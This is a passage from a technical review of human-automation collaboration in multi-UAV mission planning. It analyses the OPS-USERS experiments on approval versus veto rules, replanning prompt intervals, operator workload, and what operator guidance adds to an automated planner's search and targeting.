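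Because OPS-USERS always required approval, its experiments do not measure what a veto would have cost, but a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed plan is bad, *G* the benefit of a good plan and *L* the harm done by a bad one. Assume that an operator who responds in time always decides correctly. If the operator does not respond, the expected costs are

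approval: (1 − *q*) × *G*  veto: *q* × *L*

If one plan in ten is bad, giving the operator a veto is better than requiring approval as long as the harm from a bad plan is less than nine times the benefit of a good one. That may well hold for a change in which UAV watches which target, since the next replan can reverse it, but it does not hold for a missile strike, which cannot be reversed. A slower operator makes both rules work less well but does not change which is better.

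If the operator must approve each plan, new tracking and attack tasks wait until the operator accepts the next one, so a slow operator delays them. Vehicles with time to spare can keep searching, but a target that one of them found a minute ago may be moving out of reach. If the operator has a veto instead, plans take effect before anyone has examined them. With a new plan ready about every ten seconds, an operator who needs 15 seconds to judge one would fall behind at once unless the system held some plans back. The planner could also keep changing the team's tasks in response to noisy data, with nobody to stop it.

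It is optimistic to assume that operators who respond decide correctly, because requiring approval does not ensure that they evaluate the plan before clicking. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the person who played the obedient operator generally responded in less than half a second. A busy operator who accepts plans that quickly gives no more protection against bad plans than one who misses the deadline for a veto.

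If the operator leaves the console but the radio link still works, a veto rule lets the ground station keep updating the plan, while an approval rule freezes the task list. If the link between the ground station and the vehicles fails, the choice of rule makes no difference in OPS-USERS, because new plans come from the ground station and cannot reach the vehicles. The vehicles continue with the tasks the operator last approved. To take on new tasks while the link is down, they would have to approve their own plans, and the operator could not veto them.

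A designer can require the operator's consent for some decisions and not others. OPS-USERS lets the vehicles refuel and trade approved tasks without consent, but requires it for a new task list and again for each missile launch.

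## How often operators replan and what it does to the mission

Frequent reviews of new plans keep the team's task list up to date but take up the operator's time. The MIT group's experiments on how often to ask for a review seem to conflict. In the first, prompting operators more often made the mission go worse. In a later one, operators replanned more in the missions where the vehicles covered the most ground.

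### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) prompted operators to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each prompt alerted the operator that a better plan was ready. Operators could ignore a prompt or replan without one, so the experimenters did not control how often operators actually replanned.

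Shorter intervals between prompts to replan led to higher operator utilization and poorer performance. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, report that operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between replans, possibly because they were bored. The slowest condition therefore did not really test replanning every two minutes, and the three conditions probably differed less in how often operators replanned than in how often they were prompted.

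The MIT group called operators who reviewed new plans when prompted "consenters" and those who did not "dissenters", with a mixed group in between. Consenters agreed only to look at a plan and could still change or reject it. At least a third of the operators ignored the preset replanning intervals. In surveys after each mission, about 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner, though they were not necessarily the same people who ignored the intervals.

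Operators who worked with the planner's prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. Cummings and colleagues describe operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans of their own, which added to their workload and kept the vehicles from performing at full capacity.

Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft in general, while people with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner and perform better. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the findings matter for selecting and training operators. The case for selection is weaker than the case against rapid prompting, because the experimenters set the prompt intervals but participants chose whether to consent. Someone who finds the displays easy to use may consent more often and also find more targets, without the first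 causing the second. In that case, persuading a dissenter to follow the prompts might achieve little.

### How reviews fill an operator's time

Frequent prompts could overload an operator, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each review takes 15 seconds and the operator answers every prompt. The share of time spent on reviews is the review time divided by the prompt interval. If other duties, such as identifying targets and answering messages, take another 30% of the operator's time, the totals are as follows.

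| Prompt every | Time on reviews | Total busy time | Longest review that keeps the total within 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 50% | 80% | 12 s |
| 45 s | 33% | 63% | 18 s |
| 120 s | 12.5% | 42.5% | 48 s |

Only the 30-second interval exceeds the 70% level at which performance reportedly falls. But the 15-second review time and the 30% are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both. If reviews took 20 seconds, the 45-second interval would also exceed the limit, at 74%. If they took 10 seconds, none of the three intervals would. An obedient operator, who accepts every plan within about half a second, would spend less than 2% of the mission on reviews even with a prompt every 30 seconds.

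The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to switch tasks. An operator who returns from the comparison tool has to find out what has changed on the map before carrying on. If that takes three seconds, each prompt takes up 18 seconds instead of 15, and the total at 30-second intervals rises to 90%. The recorded utilization would not include those three seconds, because OPS-USERS does not count monitoring as busy time.

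The 70% figure itself deserves some caution. There are good reasons to expect trouble before an operator is busy all the time, because tasks do not arrive neatly one after another. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a task waits before one person can start on it, if tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length:

average wait = average task length × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

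With 15-second tasks, the average wait is 15 seconds at 50% utilization, 35 seconds at 70%, 60 seconds at 80% and more than two minutes at 90%. The wait grows steadily faster as utilization rises, with no sudden change at 70%. A target may move a long way while waiting to be identified. The wait a mission can tolerate depends on how fast its targets move, so a threshold found in one simulation may not apply to another.

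Clare bases his account of overload on the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which holds that more workload improves performance up to a point and then harms it. The law does not specify where that point lies. The direct way to find it would be to assign people to different levels of utilization and compare the results, but none of the OPS-USERS experiments described here did this. They recorded utilization as an outcome. A person who struggles with the interface takes longer over every task, which raises their utilization, and the same difficulty may also make them perform badly.

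Most operators may not have come near the limit in any case. In the 20-minute missions Clare analyzed, operators were busy about 60% of the time at the start and 30% by the end. These are averages over all 60 missions, so some operators may well have passed 70% for a while in the opening minutes.

A separate experiment that Clare and Cummings published in 2011 tested operators under high task load, when the mission demanded more of them. Clare cites it alongside the first experiment as evidence that rapid replanning can raise workload and lower performance. The experiment also supported the basic design of OPS-USERS, in which the operator gives goals to the whole team of vehicles. Under high task load, this design kept workload lower than a centralized system in which the operator controlled individual vehicles, with comparable performance. This suggests that a difference in workload does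 not always change mission performance, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

### Letting operators set the interval

Because so many operators had ignored the preset intervals, Clare and colleagues added a dial to the map display. It let the operator choose any prompt interval from 1 to 360 seconds, or switch the prompts off. The dial changed only how often the operator received a prompt.

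Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 each carried out three 15-minute missions, which began with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. If the dial was left unchanged, a mission would have room for 30, 20 or seven prompts. About a third of the participants had military experience. All had used the simulation before, 16 of them in an experiment at least a month earlier and the other 13 in 30 minutes of practice just before this one.

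Operators changed the interval in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Only two of the 29 operators never changed it. Twelve kept the 30-second setting, 13 kept the 45-second setting, and eight kept the 120-second setting. Those who changed the interval did so about two and a half times per mission on average.

The starting value had a lasting influence, which Clare and colleagues call a framing effect. To measure it, they calculated the average interval during each mission, weighted by how long each setting was in force:

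average interval = (sum of each setting × the time it was in force) ÷ mission time

| Starting interval | Average over the mission | Average at the end | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65 s | 71 s | 30 s |
| 45 s | 70 s | 81 s | 45 s |
| 120 s | 102 s | 94 s | 68.5 s |

The averages over the whole mission exclude ten missions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point, and the end-of-mission figures exclude four missions that ended with the prompts off.

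Part of the difference in the mission averages is built into the formula, because the starting value counts for as long as the operator leaves it in place. Suppose two operators both want a prompt every 90 seconds and both change the dial after three minutes. The one who started at 30 seconds has an average of 78 seconds and the one who started at 120 has an average of 96, although their preferences are the same. The settings at the end of the mission are a fairer test. The difference between them was smaller and the statistical evidence for it weaker, with a p-value of 0.041 compared with less than 0.001 for the mission averages. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.)

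The averages also converged. The shortest and longest starting intervals were 90 seconds apart, but the corresponding averages were only 22 seconds apart by the end. The medians for the two shorter starting intervals didn't change, partly because so many people left the dial alone. The framing effect may therefore be due as much to people not bothering to adjust it as to the starting value changing what interval they thought was reasonable.

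The average time between operators' actual replans did not differ significantly across the three starting intervals (p = 0.466), so operators seem to have had their own preferred pace. The starting interval did affect how much they varied, with a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds after a 30-second start and 13 seconds after a 120-second start. Operators all tended to replan rapidly when prompts were frequent, but only some did when prompts were rare.

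Operators' dial settings had a correlation of only 0.325 with how often they replanned, although Clare and colleagues write that the two "aligned closely". Squaring the correlation suggests that the settings account for about a tenth of the variation between missions in how often operators replanned, so a dial setting is a poor guide to how often an operator will open the comparison tool.

### Performance with an adjustable interval

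The starting interval made a difference to three of the four measures of performance, as the following results from Clare and colleagues show.

| Measure | Effect of the starting interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Lowest at 30 s | below 0.001 |
| Time that targets were tracked | Lowest at 30 s | below 0.001 |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Highest at 45 s | below 0.001 |
| Area coverage | No significant difference | 0.214 |
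| Utilization | No significant difference | 0.318 |

Operators' ratings of their own workload also hardly differed, averaging between 2.7 and 2.8 out of five in all three conditions. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial allowed operators to regulate their workload, since shorter intervals had raised utilization in the first experiment. That is plausible, but the follow-up had no comparison group with fixed prompts. Everyone in it had also used the simulation before, and practice may have helped them ignore prompts they did not need. The dial did not improve performance overall, and deciding how to set it may have taken some attention.

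Overload doesn't explain these results well. Missions that began with 30-second prompts went worse, yet the operators were no busier and replanned no more often on average, so something else must have lowered performance. The alerts themselves are one candidate, because a flashing button and a sound can break an operator's concentration even if the operator ignores them. However, the average interval during a mission had no significant correlation with any measure of performance, whereas operators who set longer intervals should have done better if the alerts were the cause.

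The first few minutes may matter most. No targets are on the map at the start, so an operator who is distracted then may leave the vehicles searching in poor places and never catch up. This would explain why the starting interval mattered and the average interval did not, but nobody has tested it.

Differences between the missions could also explain the results. Clare and colleagues used three missions, which they describe as similar in difficulty, and varied the order of the starting intervals across participants. They do not say whether they paired every mission with every interval. If the 30-second interval always came with the same mission, and that mission's targets were slightly harder to find, the results would look the same. The first experiment also found that rapid prompting did harm, which makes it less likely that the missions explain everything.

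More replanning can also help with one part of a mission and harm another. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) describes an experiment with the same design, in which more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well. The team probably destroyed more targets because new attack tasks spent less time waiting for approval. The average wait is 15 seconds if approvals come every 30 seconds, and a minute if they come every two minutes.

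New tracking tasks also wait for approval, so the same argument should apply to tracking, and the poorer tracking must have another cause. Operators cannot see the map while they compare plans, so they may be slower to notice that they are losing a target. Frequent new task lists might also pull vehicles off targets they were about to revisit, much as churning does. Whatever the cause, a commander who mainly wants to destroy hostile targets might prefer a shorter replanning interval than one who wants to know where every target is.

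### The best and worst missions

The evidence for frequent replanning comes from the 60 missions that Clare analyzed in his 2013 thesis. In these missions, operators received an alert whenever a new plan passed the 5% improvement threshold, rather than at fixed intervals.

Clare first sorted the missions by area coverage, the percentage of the search area that vehicles had visited at least once. He used clustering, a statistical method that groups similar values, and found 11 missions with high coverage, 26 with low coverage and 23 in between. Coverage averaged 76.6% in the high group and 61.7% over all the missions.

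Operators in the high group replanned more often (p = 0.003), spent less time evaluating new plans (p = 0.022) and created more search tasks (p < 0.001), but they were not significantly busier. They also rated the planner's proposals lower (p = 0.007), which suggests that dissatisfaction may have prompted them to step in.

Operators can replan more often without spending more time on it. For example, an operator who reviews four plans in two minutes, at 15 seconds each, spends half the time reviewing. One who reviews six plans in the same period, at ten seconds each, also spends half the time reviewing but replans 50% more often.

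The result for replanning frequency is stronger than the one for review time. Clare recorded six measures of operators' behaviour and workload, and each additional comparison raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.008. The p-values for replans and search tasks fall below that threshold, but the one for review time does not.

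The review-time figures also appear to come from 29 of the 37 missions in the two groups, judging by the degrees of freedom Clare reports for the test. An operator who did not replan during one of Clare's two-minute periods would have had no review time for that period. If that is why the eight missions are missing, the comparison leaves out the people who replanned least.

Each mission also counts as a separate case in these tests, although 30 people carried out all 60. Someone who was good at the task could appear in the high group twice, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Comparing only the best and worst missions also tends to make differences look larger than they are across all operators. Clare chose the groups after the missions, so the comparison cannot show that replanning more often caused the vehicles to cover more ground. For example, people who understand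 the displays quickly can review plans faster, replan more often and choose better places to search.

The pattern also does not extend to other kinds of success. When Clare sorted the same missions by the number of targets found, the operators in the best and worst missions did not differ significantly in anything they did.

### Explaining the conflict

The two bodies of evidence might conflict because prompts interrupt operators, while operators who decide for themselves when to replan can pick a convenient moment. Operators in the 60 missions could set their own pace, and the best performers chose a fast one. But the dissenters in the first experiment also chose when to replan, and their rapid replanning was associated with more work and poorer results, so freedom to choose is not enough to make frequent replanning beneficial. The system in the 60 missions also gave alerts, and Clare's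 comparison does not separate replans that followed an alert from those that did not.

Much of the conflict between these findings disappears when area coverage is separated from other measures. In the 60 missions, frequent replanning was associated with high coverage but not with more targets found. In the adjustable-prompt experiment, starting with rapid prompts reduced the number of targets found and the time they were tracked, but had no significant effect on coverage.

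Search tasks may explain why coverage and replanning go together. Every new search task calls for a replan, and the system displays a reminder to do one. In Clare's data, operators who created more search tasks also replanned more (a correlation of 0.567) and covered more ground (0.446). The extra replans in the best missions may be largely a by-product of good search tasks. Clare built this view into his simulation model, where search tasks affect coverage and replans follow from them. If so, an operator who replanned more often without adding search tasks would gain little coverage.

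Review time could still play a part, and so could a moderate optimum, meaning an interval that is neither too short nor too long. The two ideas fit together. If new tasks wait half an interval on average, a longer interval costs more in delay. A shorter one costs more in the operator's time. With *I* for the interval and *r* for the time per review, the total cost can be written as

cost = *a* × *I* ÷ 2 + *b* × *r* ÷ *I*

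where *a* is the cost of each second of average delay and *b* is the cost of keeping the operator busy with reviews all the time. The cost is lowest when

*I* = √(2 × *b* × *r* ÷ *a*)

If the best replanning interval is 45 seconds for an operator who takes 15 seconds per review, it is about 37 seconds for one who takes ten seconds and 90 seconds for one who takes a full minute. On this reasoning, which does not require a threshold at 70%, no single interval is best for all operators. Fast reviewers should replan more often, as the operators in the best missions did, but the same pace would burden slow ones.

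However, the evidence for a moderate optimum is weak. In the adjustable-prompt experiment, only the number of hostile targets destroyed was highest at 45 seconds. For targets found and time tracked, 30 seconds was clearly worst. Three starting values are too few to locate a peak, and operators could change the interval. The average interval did not correlate with performance. This does not rule out a peak, because a measure that rises and then falls can have a correlation near zero, but it is equally consistent with the interval making no difference within the range operators chose.

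The data show that self-chosen replanning is not always harmless and that overload cannot explain the results of the adjustable-prompt experiment. They cannot separate the effect of faster reviews from that of greater skill. An experiment to do so would have to vary the prompt interval and the review time independently, perhaps by giving half the operators a simpler comparison display, and use every mission with every combination. It would also need to record whether each replan followed an alert or a new search task, since opening the comparison tool to send an aircraft to an unsearched inlet is different from opening it because a button is flashing.

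## What operator guidance adds to the planner's own performance

Comparing operators with one another doesn't show whether the vehicles would have done just as well without guidance, so Cummings and colleagues took nine operators from the experiment with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds and compared them with an obedient operator, who accepted every plan immediately and added nothing.

One person played the obedient operator in 27 ten-minute runs, nine at each interval. A person was still needed because the planner cannot identify targets or approve missile launches. The nine operators who guided the planner were the consenters, who reviewed plans when prompted. They used what-if queries to change about 30% of the proposed plans and could create search tasks whenever they liked, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the queries from that of the search tasks.

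### Results by task

| Measure | Guided teams compared with obedient runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | Up to 30% higher at 30 and 45 s, no significant difference at 120 s | below 0.001 overall, 0.411 at 120 s |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, up to 50% more | below 0.001 |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable gain | not given |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference | 0.974 |

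The number of targets found is a better measure of search quality than area coverage. Revisiting an area doesn't increase coverage, but it can reveal targets that have moved there since the last search. At the 120-second interval, guided and obedient teams covered about the same area, but the guided teams found over 20% more targets. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators were better at judging both where to search and when to return.

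The evidence that the coverage gain disappears at 120 seconds is weak. A test of whether the gain changed with the interval gave a p-value of 0.501, so the gain may have differed between intervals only by chance.

Operators had little room to improve tracking, because the planner kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time without their help. They could influence tracking only indirectly, by helping to find lost targets. A mission with more targets might have left them more to do.

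Teams searched better with guidance but did not destroy more hostile targets within ten minutes, which is harder to explain. Guidance could not speed up the attack much, because once the operator labelled a target hostile, the armed aircraft followed it and waited for permission to fire. But teams that find more targets should also have more to attack. The extra targets may have been friendly or unknown, or may have turned up too late for the armed aircraft to reach them.

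### Why the obedient runs covered more ground at longer intervals

In the obedient runs, area coverage rose steadily as the interval lengthened. This is probably because new tracking and attack tasks waited longer for approval, leaving the vehicles more time to search.

Suppose a vehicle tracks a target for 30 seconds and then searches until the operator approves its next tracking task. If the operator accepts each plan immediately, the average wait is half the interval between prompts. The vehicle then spends a third of its time searching when prompts come every 30 seconds (15 of every 45 seconds) and two thirds when they come every 120 seconds (60 of every 90).

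This mechanism also complicates the comparison, because the vehicles can keep searching while an operator evaluates a plan, and the obedient operator gave them no extra time to do so. If a review takes 15 seconds, the example changes as follows.

| Prompt every | Time spent searching if the operator accepts at once | Time spent searching if the operator takes 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 33% | 50% |
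| 45 s | 43% | 56% |
| 120 s | 67% | 71% |

Slow approval alone would thus give the guided teams much more search time at the short intervals but hardly any more at 120 seconds, which resembles the pattern in the coverage results. Some of the coverage gain may therefore come from the delay rather than the operators' choices, but the delay does not explain the targets found at the 120-second interval. An obedient operator who waited 15 seconds before accepting each plan would have been a fairer baseline.

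The choice of interval matters too. Coverage in the obedient runs was highest at 120 seconds and showed no sign of levelling off, so the planner might have done better with a longer interval. With each side at its best interval, guidance had no clear advantage in coverage, but it did have one in targets found.

### Dividing the work

Cummings and colleagues used these results to propose which tasks the operator and the planner should share:

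| Task | Who should do it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Operator and planner together | Guided teams found more targets |
| Identifying targets | Operator | Mistakes are grave and automatic recognition was poor |
| Tracking | Planner | Guidance brought no measurable gain |
| Destroying hostile targets | Operator and planner together | The planner positions the aircraft, the operator decides whether to fire |

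The experiment did not test what would happen if software identified the targets or approved the launches, because a person did both in the obedient runs as well. The argument for leaving identification to people was based on the state of automatic target recognition around 2012, but the argument for having them approve missile launches is based on the gravity of the decision, so better software would not necessarily change it.

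The division also depends on how busy the operator is. The nine consenters were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance reportedly suffers. An operator with more vehicles or more targets to identify might not have time to guide the search.

### Nine operators out of 31

The nine guided operators in this comparison were the consenters, whom Cummings and colleagues selected after the experiment because they had performed significantly better than the other 22 participants. None of the nine had military experience.

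Choosing the best performers can create an apparent gain even if guidance does nothing. If the scores of 31 operators differ only by luck, the best nine will still average more than one standard deviation above the mean. That would look like a gain of 11% or 12% if the standard deviation were 10% of the mean, but a gain of 50% would require a standard deviation of over 40%. The researchers also grouped operators by their response to prompts rather than by score, which leaves less room for luck. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

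The more serious problem is that the nine may have been the most able operators. In that case the results show what good operators add, which is useful for selecting operators but of little use for estimating what the average one adds. If the nine covered 30% more ground than the obedient operator and the other 22 only matched it, the average gain for all 31 would be about 9%.

### All operators in longer missions

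Clare later compared the missions of all the operators with a 20-minute mission run by an obedient operator, in which the vehicles covered 56.2% of the search area. Coverage in the 60 guided missions described earlier averaged 61.7%, which is 5.5 percentage points, or 10%, higher than in the obedient run. The 11 missions with the highest coverage averaged 76.6%, which is 36% higher than the obedient run.

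In a further experiment, 48 people flew two missions each and achieved a similar average coverage of 63.0%. Coverage was higher than in the obedient run in 80 of the 96 missions and lower in the other 16, so an operator's involvement does not always help. The best mission reached 85.0%.

These comparisons have a weak baseline because Clare used a single obedient run. One run cannot show how much coverage would vary if the same person repeated it. If that run happened to be five percentage points below what an obedient operator usually achieves, the average gain in the 60 missions would almost vanish. Adding more guided missions would not help, since all of them are measured against the same uncertain figure. The 27 obedient runs in the earlier experiment give a much firmer baseline, though for a more select group of operators.

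Training people to work like the group in the best 11 missions should not be expected to produce the same 36% gain, because the best 11 of 60 obedient runs would also have beaten the average obedient run. However, the best missions do show that the same kind of fleet could cover far more ground in 20 minutes than it did under the planner alone, which leaves considerable room for improvement through an operator or better software.

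### Whether a better search algorithm would do as well

An operator can compensate for a short planning horizon or contribute knowledge that the planner lacks. A longer horizon would reduce the need for help with distant areas, but the operator would still have to supply facts such as which inlet smugglers prefer on a particular coast.

Operators in the OPS-USERS experiment had little opportunity to use that kind of knowledge. The simulated targets followed preset paths, and the consenters had no military experience. The messages from the command centre dealt with permission to fire, changes of priority and questions about the mission's status. Most of the gain in search therefore probably came from operators compensating for the planner's four-waypoint limit, and better software might do the same.

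Whitten's 2010 master's thesis, *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, compared the local search in OPS-USERS with a global strategy that used more information to extend the planning horizon. The global strategy found more targets, both with and without a simulated human operator. The simulated operator's guidance evidently did not make up for everything the local search missed. But a simulated operator follows programmed rules, so the comparison cannot establish what a person would add to the global search.

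Studies of delivery planning show more clearly how computing time and human guidance can substitute for each other. In the vehicle routing problem, a planner has to assign customers to trucks with limited capacity, deliver within each customer's time window, and use as few trucks and as little driving as possible. *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) introduced a system in which a person steers the computer's search for better routes. The user can mark some customers as free to move and others as fixed, so that the computer concentrates on the part of the problem that looks promising. In an example with seven items to put in order, three such marks cut the number of possible arrangements from 5,040 to 12.

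*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) reviews the results of this project. On standard routing problems, solutions averaged 11.88 trucks after 90 minutes of preparatory computation and 90 minutes of guided search. The same algorithm running alone for 20 hours averaged 12.06. The best solutions known at the time averaged 11.5, so guidance closed about a third of the gap between the unguided results and the best known ones.

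They also tested a stronger algorithm on two other problems: delivering as many packages as possible within a maximum distance, and arranging a diagram so that as few lines as possible cross. Four students with two to four hours of training guided the search for ten minutes on 20 examples of each problem. The table compares their results with those of the same algorithm running alone for different lengths of time.

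| Unguided running time | Package delivery: guided better / worse | Diagrams: guided better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 min | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 min | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 min | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

How easily computing time can replace human guidance depends on the problem. For package delivery, guided search clearly outperformed unguided search when both had ten minutes, but it had no advantage once the unguided search had 20. For the diagrams, two and a half hours of unguided computation only matched ten minutes of guidance.

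*Investigating Human-Computer Optimization* (Scott, Lesh and Klau, 2001) found that human guidance helped most in short searches. Three experienced users focused the computer's search on parts of a delivery schedule, and their results were compared with those of an unfocused search. All three were ahead for the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one was after two minutes. In a follow-up, two novices did better than the unfocused search even over the full two minutes. These groups were very small, but the early advantage suggests that guidance could help in OPS-USERS, where the planner has only one second to choose a search path.

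In the same study, the three users were much better at deciding when to stop a search than at choosing which customers to reassign. When they tried to pick individual customers whose reassignment would improve the schedule, 9% to 19% of their choices were right, compared with 11% for random picks. They stopped searches after just under a minute on average and obtained 74% to 81% of the improvement available in two minutes, while always stopping at 60 seconds would have given 68%. This suggests that designers should test each kind of intervention separately before concluding that a person adds value.

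Scott and colleagues warn that beating an unfocused search does not prove that people are better than computers at focusing a search, since software might someday copy the users' strategies. Klau and colleagues describe a similar case from their work on packing rectangles into the smallest space. They noticed that their program kept exploring arrangements it could have ruled out, so they added rules to reject them. The improved program solved problems with 25 rectangles in an average of 96 seconds, whereas the best published results had been more than 5% above the optimum.

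On larger packing problems, two hours of computation produced packings about 3% to 4% above the optimum, and users still brought them one percentage point closer in about 15 minutes on average. Having a target score may have helped them. On a simplified protein-folding problem, however, users had difficulty guiding the search at all, possibly because the geometry was unintuitive.

All these problems stay the same while the user thinks, and the computer has complete information about the trucks and customers or the shapes to pack. A UAV operator has less time because the targets keep moving, but may notice things missing from the planner's model. More computation can replace the operator's help in searching for a solution to a known problem, but it cannot provide the missing information.

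To measure what operators add beyond compensating for a short-sighted search, researchers would need to test them with both the local and the global search and compare each with obedient runs. Some missions should include clues that a person can understand but the planner cannot use, such as a report that boats are sheltering from a storm. If guidance without clues helped with the local search but not the global one, the gain would come from compensating for the four-waypoint limit. Any additional gain with clues would come from the operator's own knowledge.

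## When operator changes conflict with the planner's assumptions

An operator with information the planner lacks can pass it on only by changing the problem the planner solves, for example by adding a search task or giving one goal more weight. The planner then calculates a new plan, assuming that its objective function is right, every vehicle works, messages arrive promptly and nothing else changes before the vehicles settle their assignments. When one of those assumptions is false, a sensible request can produce a bad plan. Even a correct request can lower the plan score.

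### What a forced task costs

In the earlier auction example, vehicle A starts at position 0 and does the task at 2, while B starts at 10 and does the tasks at 9 and 6. Suppose the operator now hears that a boat is about to leave a cove at position −4, and requires a visit there by time 4. B is 14 seconds away, so A has to leave for the cove at once. A would then reach the task at 2 ten seconds into the mission. B can get there after eight, so B takes it.

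| Task at | Original plan | Plan with the forced visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A after 2 s, worth 8.1 | B after 8 s, worth 4.3 |
| 6 | B after 4 s, worth 6.6 | B after 4 s, worth 6.6 |
| 9 | B after 1 s, worth 9.0 | B after 1 s, worth 9.0 |
| Total | 23.7 | 19.9 |

The visit lowers the score for the original tasks by 3.8 points, the same loss as if A had broken down, since B does all three tasks either way. An operator who looks only at the plan score sees a 16% drop, because the score doesn't include the value of the visit unless somebody assigns one. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on that value. If intercepting the boat would be worth ten points, the operator should send A only if the chance of finding the boat there is better than 38%.

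Assigning the visit a value does not guarantee that the auction will include it. Suppose the visit is worth 4.2 points if a vehicle arrives in time. Including it would raise the plan's total to 24.1, but the auction would still leave it out. A has already claimed the task at 2 for 8.1 points and would earn only 7.7 by making the visit first and doing that task late. A's calculation does not account for B's ability to take over the task at 2. If the visit is worth between 3.8 and 4.6 points, an operator who forces it into the plan raises the total under the planner's own formula.

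### Changing the objective function during a mission

Operators can also change the formula itself, and Clare's 2010 experiment tested whether this helps. Thirty people took part, most of them students, with an average age of 21. Ten kept the standard formula, ten could select one of five priorities at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each participant did a 15-minute practice session and then two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. (Clare later sorted these same 60 missions by area coverage, so the best and worst missions in that analysis come from operators with different controls.)

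In one mission the orders stayed the same throughout: track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other they changed every five minutes, as Clare and colleagues set out:

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets; tracking is a low priority; no attacks |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest; second, track known targets; no attacks |
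| 10–15 | Track all targets closely; second, conserve fuel; third, destroy hostile targets |
| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets |

The orders for minutes 10 to 15 rank three goals, but neither set of controls let the operator enter a ranking. An operator limited to one priority had to drop two of the goals. An operator who selected all three gave them equal weight, so a plan that gained 0.2 in fuel efficiency and lost 0.1 in tracking would have scored higher, even though the orders put tracking first. Clare recommended trying ranked priorities, or high, medium and low settings, in future work.

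Each pair of figures in the table gives the average result for the mission with constant orders, then for the mission with changing orders. The p-values are for the difference between the three groups over both missions.

| Measure | Fixed formula | One priority at a time | Any combination | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 61% / 60% | 62% / 61% | 64% / 63% | 0.712 |
| Targets found | 72% / 90% | 87% / 91% | 84% / 89% | 0.165 |
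| Time that targets were tracked | 90% / 88% | 85% / 85% | 91% / 89% | 0.160 |
| Utilization | 40% / 45% | 43% / 46% | 39% / 41% | 0.340 |
| Questions answered correctly | 80% / 70% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 95% | 0.046 |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 40% / 47% | 63% / 77% | 65% / 90% | 0.006 |
| Rating of own performance (1–5) | 2.8 / 3.0 | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.7 | below 0.001 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.9 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 0.002 |

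An adjustable formula did not significantly improve any overall measure of mission performance, including the number of hostile targets destroyed. The widest gap was in targets found under constant orders, where operators with the fixed formula found 72% and those who could select one priority found 87%. This was unexpected, because an adjustable formula should help most when orders change, yet the gap almost vanished under changing orders. The changing orders began by telling everybody to search, whereas the constant orders did not mention searching, so operators with adjustable formulas may have used them to search without being asked. A rough t-test on the 72% and 87% gives a p-value of about 0.005, but that overstates the evidence because the comparison was chosen after seeing all the results.

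Across all three groups, operators found 90% of the targets when the orders changed and 81% when they did not (p = 0.005). Clare suggests that the new orders reminded operators of their goals, or that the targets in that mission were easier to find. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each type of mission had its own target positions.

### Single priorities and mistakes

Operators who could select only one priority did well at the one they selected. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the top priority, they found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, while the other two groups found 5.8 and 5.9 (p = 0.02).

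However, three of these ten operators destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If three of the 30 operators made this mistake at random, all three would be in this group only about 3% of the time. To make the mistake, an operator had to select attacks as the priority and then approve the launch. Operators in this group changed the formula 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for those who could combine priorities. Clare suggests that so many changes may have made errors more likely, though inexperience, training or the design of the display could also explain them.

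The number of changes was also related to area coverage. Among the operators with adjustable formulas, Clare's regression predicts 1.2 percentage points more coverage for each additional change in total, but 38 points less for each additional change per visit to the comparison tool. If two operators each make 20 changes, one over 40 visits (0.5 per visit) and the other over 25 (0.8 per visit), the regression predicts about 11 points more coverage for the first. Clare thinks that operators who made fewer changes per visit had more time to watch the map. But for a given total, fewer changes per visit also means more visits, so the result may reflect the link between frequent replanning and coverage.

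### Awareness, workload and confidence

Clare also measured situation awareness, or how well operators knew what was happening in the mission, in two ways. Operators had to answer questions from the command centre, and to correct the labels on unknown targets when it sent intelligence about which were hostile or friendly. Those who could combine priorities did best on both measures. Clare argues that choosing priorities encourages operators to keep track of changes in the mission and helps them predict what the vehicles will do next.

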